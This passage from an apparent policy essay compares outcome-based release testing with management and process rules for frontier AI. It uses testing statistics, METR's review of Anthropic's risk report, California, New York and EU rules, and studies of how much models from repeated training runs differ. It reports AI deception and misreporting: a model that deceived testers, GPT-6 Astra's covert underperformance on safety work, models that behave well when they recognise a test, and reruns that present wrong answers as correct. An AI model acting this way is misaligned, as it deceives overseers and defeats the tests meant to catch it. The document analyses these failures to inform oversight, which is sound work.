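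This is an example of an outcome gate. OpenAI could decide not to release this model without knowing which training step had gone wrong or whether a rerun would have turned out better. The company also gave up a planned release in a competitive market. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

The public accounts of the failure give no technical cause, and no scores, pass mark or comparison that would show how far the model fell short. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the procedure tends to produce deceptive models or whether this run was unlucky. This uncertainty doesn't affect the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it makes the next model much harder to predict. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public can't compare the two models'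 results on the tests that the earlier model failed.

This one case shows that a developer's tests can stop a release, but not how often bad models pass them, because a bad model that passes looks just like a good one until something goes wrong. OpenAI also chose the tests, ran them and made the decision. A company under more financial pressure could have lowered its standard and released the model, and no US law on release testing would have stopped it. Supporters of a legal gate can fairly cite the case as evidence that such gates are practical and as a reason not to leave them to the developer.

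### What 3,000 clean answers can rule out

Release testing has statistical limits even when everyone is honest. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the requests users will make, and the model gives no dangerous answer. By the zero-failure bound, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would give about a million dangerous answers over a billion uses.

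The same test is extremely good at finding common faults. A model that fails once in 100 uses has a probability of 0.99^3000 of passing, which is less than one in a trillion. But for a model that fails once in 10,000 uses, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − 0.0001)^3000 ≈ 0.74.

About three times out of four, the tester would find nothing wrong with a model that went on to fail 100,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, which is more than the billion uses the testing was supposed to protect.

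These figures are also optimistic, because test prompts are rarely independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and produce many variants of each. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 30 scenarios with 100 variants apiece, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59,

and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 5%. The correction is only approximate when failures are rare, but the problem is real. A hundred variants of the same question mostly give evidence about that question.

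Attackers are even harder to test for. Ordinary users send something like a random sample of requests, while an attacker searches for a wording that gets past the safeguards and can then publish it. A failure that random testing would find once in a million prompts may then be easy for anyone to reproduce. Testers therefore also try to break the model deliberately. If they find no failures, the zero-failure bound does not apply, because they did not choose their prompts at random. They have learned only that people with their skill could not break the model in the time they had.

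For the most serious harms, testers can check whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. If biologists do everything they can to get useful help with a pathogen and the model's answers are consistently wrong, then how often the model would agree to help matters much less. This is probably the strongest kind of evidence a release test can give, and it suits the four areas on Amodei's list. It still depends on how well the testers draw out what the model can do, and they can no longer get it once models have the ability.

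### When the same model gets different scores

Test scores can vary even when the weights stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation using 60,000 attempts by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents attempted SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Developers often report the share of tasks an agent solves in a single pass through such a benchmark. For the same agent, that share differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass the researchers used. One cause is that a small difference early in an attempt can change the steps the agent takes afterward.

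This spread comes from testing one model repeatedly, so it is separate from run-to-run variation. If the two are independent, the variance of a measured score across reruns of a procedure is

σ_T² + σ_E² / k

where σ_T is the spread between trained models, σ_E is the spread of a single model's scores, and k is the number of times the tester repeats the test on each model. Repeating the test shrinks the second term as much as the tester can afford, but does nothing to the first. A regulator who only has to judge one model can ignore σ_T, which is the main advantage of an outcome rule.

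Noise in the test still matters near a pass mark. Suppose the mark is 70, the model's true average is 69, and single-pass scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The model should fail, but if the scores are normally distributed, it will pass on one attempt with probability

1 − Φ((70 − 69)/1.5) ≈ 25%.

If the tester averages nine passes through the test, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the chance of wrongly approving the model falls to about 2%. A law that sets a threshold should therefore specify the number of passes and require the developer to report all of them. This weakness is easier to fix than the others in release testing.

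Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, nine passes will give a precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but not of how it behaves elsewhere. Monitoring can have similar blind spots, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence

The best recent check on a developer's safety evidence is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend.

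METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

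METR agreed mainly because the model couldn't do much damage, whatever it was inclined to do. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If METR had agreed mainly because of Anthropic's alignment training, its conclusion might have carried over to the next model trained the same way, as far as variation between runs allowed. Instead, each new model needs a new assessment, and assessors will have to rely more and more on the methods that METR doubted.

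A made-up example shows how much those doubts matter. Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

If the test catches only half of the models that misbehave, a model that passes still has about an 11% chance of misbehaving. The certificate looks the same however many such models the test catches. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the test as well as the model, for example from trials in which someone deliberately trains a model to misbehave and checks whether the testers notice.

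METR's review also supports outside scrutiny, since an independent group with access to unpublished material reached a less reassuring conclusion than the public evidence suggested. A law that gave outside evaluators the same access would at least have brought these doubts to the regulator's attention before release, whereas one that let developers summarise their own tests would not have.

### Better tests, and watching what happens afterwards

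People who favour outcome rules can accept nearly all of these criticisms and reply that weak tests are a reason to build better ones. This is a strong reply to anyone who would regulate training instead, because evidence that a training step works usually depends on the same measurements. Better tests would help both kinds of rule, and testers can use them on the next model without first learning how training produced its behaviour.

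Supporters of testing finished models can also point to monitoring after release, which can detect much rarer failures than any test beforehand. A model might fail once in a million uses, in which case a test of 3,000 random prompts has about a 0.3% chance of finding the fault. Even if monitoring catches only one in every hundred failures, the first detection comes after 100 million uses on average, which a popular model may reach quickly. The developer can then correct the fault or withdraw the model. Amodei's June proposal would provide for this by letting the government reverse a release as well as block one, and by requiring developers to report serious incidents promptly.

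Reporting duties need careful definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that "critical safety incident" may be hard to define. It points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Withdrawal also stops working once people have downloaded a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy. A model with open weights should therefore face a stricter test before release than one that runs only on the developer's computers.

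Monitoring also finds faults only after they cause failures. In the example above, about 100 failures occur before anyone notices the first. That may be tolerable if each failure is bad advice that a user can ignore, but not if a single failure could help someone start an epidemic. For harms of that size, the options are to show before release that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or to control its development and use in ways that work even if the tests were wrong. In his June essay, Amodei expected that AI might eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter measures than release testing. Five months later, his plan included the power to block risky training.

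## The case for regulating how the developer manages risk

When a technology is new, a regulator will probably not know which training steps make a model safe, and will probably lack a test that reliably detects a dangerous one. The law can still require the developer to look for dangers, decide in advance what it will do about them, keep records and correct what goes wrong. The main argument for such rules is that the developer holds most of the relevant knowledge. It has the training logs, the intermediate versions of each model and the runs it abandoned, and its staff work with the models every day. OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research before anyone had built a test for it.

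Management rules also work fairly well when training outcomes vary by chance, because the developer can describe in its plan how it will test each new model and what it will do if the model fails.

### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for guardrails, so the law should instead require firms to keep it on a leash. A guardrail protects drivers without anyone attending to it, but engineers can only install one where they know the route of the road. A leash lets a dog explore, but works only while somebody holds it. For example, a guardrail such as a ban on using race as an input may not stop a model from discriminating, because the model can learn to do so from postcodes. A firm with a duty to search for discrimination is more likely to notice this.

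Coglianese and Crum's argument implies that management rules suit a technology when its products differ too much for a uniform rule, as the processes inside food and chemical plants do, when its possible harms are too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to specify and monitor, and when firms know much more than the regulator about their own products. An AI-assisted braking system doesn't meet these conditions because it has one narrow job, and they think it could reasonably face the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose language model meets all of them. Run-to-run variation adds to the differences between products, since models can differ even when one firm makes them by the same procedure.

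The potential harm also has to justify the cost. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking first whether the law would regulate a human who did the same task. They would set stricter requirements for firms whose systems have already caused trouble, which could include getting the regulator's approval for the firm's plan.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate the benefit with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the example shows how a management rule is meant to work. A reviewer can notice what a plan has left out without knowing how to fix the software.

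### A company outlasts its models

Many proposals for AI law attach duties to individual models, usually those trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach them to the company instead. One trigger they suggest is spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They don't endorse particular duties, and say that such a law could require anything from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Company-level regulation therefore need not include management rules, but the two fit together well because a company, unlike a model, can plan and keep records.

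Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Some of the AI risks Ball and Ramakrishnan describe don't belong to any single released model. For example, someone could steal a powerful training technique, or the company could use a misaligned model to build or monitor others.

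A law about models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers often make new models by adjusting or combining old ones, and a report for every small change would be pointless. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it is training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions made between those regular reports.

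They don't discuss reruns, but unpredictable runs strengthen their case. Suppose a developer runs the same post-training six times, discards five of the models because they deceived testers, and releases the sixth. If the law requires a report only on each released model, the regulator learns only about the sixth. A company-wide report would include the other five, which are much better evidence of what the developer's next model may be like. The regulator could also compare the company's predictions with its results over many models. Because the procedure will have changed between models, this record is mainly evidence of the company's judgement, which a management rule relies on.

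Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. If a law applied only to companies that had found such a property, companies would have a reason not to look for one. Applying the law to companies that spend above a set amount avoids this problem.

A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate smaller developers if dangerous abilities spread to them.

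### What current laws require about training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify training methods. The framework must cover ten topics, none of which is a training step. They include how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, but the report doesn't have to describe how the developer trained the model. A separate California law does require developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data.

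SB 53 can still make a training step compulsory indirectly. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to rerun a safety-training stage three times and reruns it only once, it has broken the law. But the developer can withdraw the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

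The law requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer's framework describes how it decides whether a version qualifies. If the developer replaces a model with one from a rerun of the same procedure, the law doesn't specify whether the replacement is a new model, a modified one or neither, a difficulty that Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw.

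New York's RAISE Act is very similar. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it around the same ten topics, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The amended law also does not prescribe training steps or require developers to describe them. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

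New York differs more in who will apply the law. An office in the Department of Financial Services will do it, which fits the comparison with banks, and large developers will pay the office's costs. The office can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, so it could probably require developers to disclose their reruns without a new statute.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of training. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* links this duty to two annexes. One of them, Annex XI, covers training methods and techniques, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise. A regulator can learn from these documents what the developer did and why, but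 the duty to keep them doesn't restrict the developer's choices.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet them. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time they release it. The report includes a "high-level description" of the training method and data, and of how they differ from those of the developer's other models. Signatories also agree to run light evaluations at points they choose, which can be during training, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

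The code comes closest to prescribing a training step in an appendix on security, which lists checking training data for signs of tampering, but a developer may use another measure that achieves the same objective.

### When a developer calls two models similar

The EU code reduces the checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. A model qualifies on a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and the developer knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk materially. The developer may then skip independent outside evaluation of the model for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified, the developer may also skip the usual six-monthly update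 of its report.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not need to repeat all the work for Sonnet. This is sensible when the main concern is a model's capabilities and the smaller model is less capable.

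The clause works less well for reruns. Two models from the same procedure share their architecture, data and safety training, and may have almost the same benchmark scores. But one may hide its mistakes much more often than the other, and the developer won't know unless it measures this. The code offers some protection, because the comparison covers a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and the developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. A developer that has read the results from Feng and colleagues would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a difference. Still, the code's definition of rigorous evaluation includes running the evaluations several times but not repeating the training. Regulators could close most of this gap by requiring developers to repeat the main tests of behaviour on every model they call similar. This would cost little because it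 needs no new training.

### Asking how many runs support a safety claim

A management rule could address run-to-run variation directly. For each safety claim that relies on the training procedure, the developer would have to state how many runs support the claim, which stages it repeated and what every run showed, including the runs it discarded.

Suppose a developer claims that its honesty training produces models that admit at least 80% of their failures. It has trained one model, which admits 92%. Under this rule it would have to write that one run supports the claim. Now suppose it repeats the post-training four more times from the same pre-trained model, and the five results are 92%, 88%, 71%, 90% and 84%. The mean is 85% and the standard deviation is about 8.4 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next run is

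85 ± 2.78 × 8.4 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 85 ± 25,

where 2.78 is the multiplier that statisticians use when they have only five results. The next model might admit only 60% of its failures. (The top of the range is above 100%, so the normal curve is only a rough guide here.) The claim was wrong anyway, because one of the five models admitted 71%.

The developer could still release the first model based on that model's own tests. But it could not use the honesty training as a reason to test the next model less thoroughly. The reruns also repeated only post-training, so they give no evidence about how much the results would vary if the developer also repeated pre-training.

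The rule sets no minimum, so a developer could truthfully report a single run every time. It might even prefer to train only once, because it would then have no bad reruns to disclose. To counter this, the AI Office could build on the European Commission's code, whose signatories must already include a safety margin for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work. It could expect that margin to cover the spread between runs, and to be wider when a claim about the procedure rests on a single run. In the example, a developer with one result might have to show a score well above 80% before relying on the training.

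### Paperwork without safety

Under this approach, a developer can write an excellent plan, file every report and still build a dangerous model. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions". SB 53 also gives developers an incentive to make vague promises rather than precise ones, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks.

Evidence from other industries suggests that planning duties can reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear (2007), who found less toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. They also cite a fall in foodborne illness after the introduction of HACCP, the food-safety planning system, based on Minor and Parrett's (2017) study of the HACCP rule for juice.

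These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easier than they are for AI. Regulators can measure chemical releases and count cases of illness, so a useless plan would probably show up in the data. Juice makers also had a dependable remedy, since heating juice kills bacteria, and the US juice rule requires a 100,000-fold reduction in the most relevant microbe, which makes it partly an outcome rule. AI developers have no step as reliable as pasteurisation for making a model honest, and nobody keeps a count of deceptive answers. The evidence is most relevant to harms that people can count, such as security breaches. It is of little use for judging plans to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because a bad plan and a good one would have the same record until the catastrophe occurred.

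Supporters reply that audits and penalties can make developers comply. An auditor with access to the training logs could check whether a developer did five reruns and reported them all. Coglianese and Crum want regulators or third parties to carry out such audits, under rules that specify what information auditors receive. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how useful access to unpublished material can be.

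Current laws make little use of this remedy. As enacted, California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties, although a summary in LegiPlex's bill tracker, *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, describes it as requiring annual independent audits. New York's amended act also requires only that description. The EU code requires outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions for similar models and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one. The developer itself checks each year whether it has followed its own framework.

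The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the law was amended, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Suppose a developer can save $5 million by skipping reruns it has promised, and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A $1 million penalty would cost it $500,000 on average, and only a $10 million penalty would cancel out the saving. The penalty for a single breach is therefore a weak deterrent, although several violations or a damaged reputation would raise the cost.

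Audits also need people who understand training. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They expected the code's strictest duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, which would give the unit roughly 7 to 20 people per company. A team that size could check a developer's records in some depth, but it would still need a standard for judging them. An auditor can confirm that five reruns took place, but none of these laws establishes whether five are enough.

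## How much models from the same training procedure differ

The choice between process rules and outcome rules depends partly on how much models vary between runs. If they vary little, a regulator can approve a training procedure after examining a few of the models it produced; otherwise, each model needs its own tests.

Researchers have measured this variation many times in small models and occasionally in medium-sized ones. Their results can seem contradictory because they measured different properties. Models from repeated runs usually have similar average scores on the task that training rewards. Their answers to individual questions vary more, and in some experiments the models differ greatly in behaviour that training did not reward.

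### Similar averages, different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pre-training runs of one procedure, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same 300 billion tokens of text, code and settings, and only the initial weights and the data order changed. On multiple-choice tests of science, reading and common sense, models of the same size scored similarly, and larger models consistently beat smaller ones except on tests that were too hard for all of them. The average score of an eleventh run could therefore have been predicted quite well from the first ten of the same size.

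Predicting its answer to a particular question would have been much harder. To measure agreement between reruns, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models use them equally often, p_e is 0.25, so

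p_o = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 63%.

Two models with almost the same score would then choose different answers to more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since small models get many questions wrong and can choose different wrong answers. But further training did not increase agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there through the final step, 143,000.

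Models fine-tuned with different seeds can also have similar average accuracy but disagree on individual questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one set of yes/no questions, the average accuracy was 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but any two of the models disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On another task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 18 points. The second result probably isn't a good guide to current models, which are far larger. The first suggests that even when average accuracy is stable, an application or diagnosis that depends on a single answer could turn out differently with a different seed.

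Two of the 50 pre-training runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only two in which the loss suddenly jumped, so a developer watching the loss would have spotted both runs during training. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, but two cases are too few to show whether such failures are more common in larger models.

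The loss varies very little between ordinary runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens. They changed both the initial weights and the data order in five runs, only the initial weights in another five, and only the data order in another five. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072, respectively. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.6, so each standard deviation was about 0.2% of the loss.

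If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105.

The measured variation is lower, and either the initial weights or the data order alone produces nearly all of it. These estimates are rough because each group has five models, but they fit earlier findings, which Kim and colleagues cite, that a little instability can cause most of the variation. A regulator who fixed the initial weights in an approved procedure but not the data order would therefore hardly reduce the variation.

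The models in this experiment also differed more than one would guess from their nearly equal losses. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of three separately trained models, the combination had a loss below 3.43, their estimate of the best that one model of unlimited size could achieve on the same data. That is an improvement of about 20 times the run-to-run standard deviation. Averaging identical models would not have lowered the loss, so the three models must have made different errors that partly cancelled out.

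### Scores after reinforcement learning

Models trained with the same reinforcement learning procedure can differ little in the ability that the reward measures, even though chance affects which text they learn from, which might make results more variable than in pre-training. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights to solve competitive programming problems, using three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. On LiveCodeBench, a standard set of such problems, the models solved about 62% on the first attempt, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Models with 7 billion weights varied slightly more, with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

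The three rewards differed in how many tests a program had to pass. The loosest used only tests with small inputs, which even a slow program can process in time, and the strictest used every test. On hard problems, 17.3% of programs ran out of time or memory after training with the loosest reward, and 8.7% after training with the strictest. The standard deviations across seeds were 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the choice of reward affected this behaviour far more than chance did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules about rewards, because the effect was large and reruns reproduced it.

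Other failures were less predictable. With the strictest reward, the share of hard problems on which the program crashed or gave a wrong answer had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, although the main score varied by only 0.2. Part of that gap may come from there being only 123 hard problems. The way a model fails may also be less repeatable than how often it succeeds.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, found similar stability in agents with 8 billion weights that carry out software and office tasks in many steps. Three near-repeats of their reinforcement learning produced models whose average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on one group of benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on another. One run used a different learning rate (step size), and the researchers saved the models at different points. Exact reruns might agree even more closely if these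 differences affected the scores, but three runs can't establish that.

Some of the apparent variation also came from the tests. When Raoof and colleagues tested one of the three models twice, its scores on most benchmarks changed by between 0.3 and 3.7 points. In *PolyPythias*, gender bias scores varied a good deal between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than to real differences between the models. A rerun study that tests each model only once tends to overstate how much the models differ.

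The agent experiment also shows that results can depend heavily on when training stops. In the main run, the average reward peaked at about 0.51, then collapsed to about 0.13. By then the model was reasoning at great length and running out of time on roughly 80% of its tasks. Raoof and colleagues kept a version saved before the collapse, and their evidence of stability applies to that earlier period. A process rule that specified the data, code and settings but not how to choose the stopping point would omit a decision that the result depended on.

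### Twenty models that differ in admitting failure

These studies mainly measured abilities, but Feng and colleagues measured a behaviour that matters for safety and found much more variation. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must reach a target by combining four numbers, using each once. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 41, one solution is 7 × 5 + 2 × 3. A program can check the answer exactly, so failures are unambiguous.

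The researchers began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on examples that included reports of failure. Then they gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and neither rewarded nor penalized reporting failures. After each run, they counted how many of the model's wrong answers included an admission that the attempt had failed. In the rest, the model either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. Depending on the run, it presented 9% to 28% of its wrong answers as correct.

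The share of puzzles solved had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across the 20 reruns. The share of failures admitted had a standard deviation of 18.9 points, about 3.9 times as large. Feng and colleagues call this selective reproducibility, because one property of the models repeats well from run to run and another doesn't. The average doesn't show how much admissions varied. The model admitted 68% of its failures before reinforcement learning, and the 20 models admitted 63% on average afterwards, but ten of them ended above the starting rate and ten below it, some far below.

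The same contrast appeared in a second set of 20 reruns from a different fine-tuned starting point and in OLMo-2-1B, a model from another developer. The table gives the ranges for four of the experiments.

| Model and what changed between runs | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, new seed | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights, new seed | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
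| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, order of arithmetic only | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, reruns with reporting requested in the prompt | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

In another 20 reruns on a different task, finding the shortest path between two points, admission rates covered nearly the full range, while the share of problems solved ranged from 46% to 61%. Eight runs with a different reinforcement learning method, PPO, also varied in how often the models admitted failure, but by less. Feng and colleagues checked whether their way of detecting admissions had created the effect. Their conclusion held when they tried broader definitions, had people or models judge outputs without knowing which run had produced them, and adjusted for test noise.

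These results are a serious problem for a regulator who approves training procedures based on test scores. All 20 models came from the same approved procedure and solved arithmetic puzzles about equally well, so a developer could truthfully report that the procedure was reproducible. That report would still badly mislead the regulator about whether the next model would admit its mistakes.

### Rounding errors and late changes

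A new seed changes several things at once, so Feng and colleagues next tested how small a change could make the models differ. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how they divided each batch into smaller groups before adding up the gradient, which alters only the rounding. Six ways of dividing the batch produced models that admitted from 19% to 85% of their failures, nearly the range that 20 different seeds had produced.

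Specifying the seed in an approved procedure would therefore have removed very little of the variation. Two developers could use the same data, code and seed on different hardware and still get models that behave quite differently.

Important differences can also arise later in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, halfway through the reinforcement learning, and continued it ten times. The continuations saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random numbers used to sample the model's answers. By step 300, one continuation admitted 11% of its failures and another 88%, while the share of puzzles they solved varied much less.

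This was the widest spread among eight such experiments. The median standard deviation within a set of continuations was 10 points, about half the figure for full reruns. By that measure, the first half of training usually determined some but not all of the final behaviour. Laws such as the draft SAFE AI Act could require tests during training. A test halfway through can reveal a problem that already exists, but a pass is weak evidence about the final model.

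### What training leaves open

Many researchers explain these differences by underspecification, a term that Feng and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. A training objective is underspecified when many different models satisfy it equally well. In the Countdown experiment, the reward depends only on the share of puzzles a model solves, not on the share of failures it admits. A model that solves 40% of puzzles and admits 90% of its failures therefore earns the same reward as one that solves 40% and admits 30%, and the reward does not correct a run that drifts from one towards the other. Because each model learns from its own sampled answers, a small early drift can also lead to more drift in the same direction.

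To test this explanation, Feng and colleagues used a phrase that has nothing to do with honesty, "Thanks for the question." In one version, some fine-tuning examples included the phrase, but nothing in the prompt indicated when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across reruns. In the other version, each prompt ended with one of two markers, and the examples taught the model to begin with the phrase after the first marker and leave it out after the second. All 20 models followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

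This is good evidence that the instability is not specific to admitting failure. Use of the same words varied widely between runs when training left it open, but was almost perfectly repeatable when a clear rule governed it. This suggests that a process rule is more likely to work than most if it requires developers to train important behaviours explicitly, instead of hoping that they survive training for something else.

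It is still hard to predict which behaviours will vary. Feng and colleagues also taught models to produce a meaningless sentence about a copper kettle after a failure. The frequency of that sentence was relatively stable, but the frequency of admissions of failure was not, even though both behaviours depend on failing. They list predicting the unstable behaviours before a large run as a problem for future work. Until someone solves it, a developer can't assume that the properties the reward omits are the ones to worry about.

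Some side effects of training are also quite regular. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. Such training tends to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls, and found no run that learned the financial advice equally well and behaved clearly better on other subjects. The largest differences between runs shrank as they tested more answers, which suggests that many of them were test noise. This was not a rerun study, because they varied the schedule and not the seed, but it suggests that behaviour the training examples don't specify can still follow quite predictably from them.

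A second possible cause of the unstable admissions is that when an answer fails, reinforcement learning makes all of its tokens less probable, including those in the sentence where the model admits the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty, and admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. Larger experiments, with up to 20 pairs, did not show that the exemption reliably made reruns more alike. The penalty can therefore lower the average admission rate without explaining why one run ends at 26% and another at 90%.

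They also looked for the point in an answer at which the models began to differ. Nearly all of them reached a place where a report of failure could begin, with a median probability of about 95%, and the differences arose after that. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them any more consistent. A person drafting a rule on honesty would be unlikely to guess that, in this format, a paragraph break steadied the behaviour more than information about the failure did. A rule about paragraph breaks would not help much either, because in other tasks and formats the models began to differ at other points.

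### Making reruns more alike

Developers can reduce the variation, though doing so sometimes has drawbacks. The most direct way is to reward the behaviour they want, which can work well for getting models to admit failure. But someone has to define the behaviour in advance and score it reliably, which is difficult for many behaviours people want from a model.

Feng and colleagues tried a more general method that needs no definition of the behaviour, which they call reference anchoring. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model for moving away from the probabilities it had assigned at the start. In simplified form, training then maximises

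reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They used β = 0.04 and applied the penalty only when the model gave a wrong answer in the correct format, so that it would interfere less with learning to solve the puzzles.

In the 1.5-billion-weight model, anchoring cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 points. Part of this reduction occurred because anchored models learned the task more slowly and so had less time to diverge. Feng and colleagues also compared them with ordinary models from an earlier stage of training, when the two groups solved the same share of puzzles on average. The ordinary models then had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so the anchored models' spread was still 36% smaller. Anchored models also solved fewer problems, about 8 percentage points fewer on the shortest-path task.

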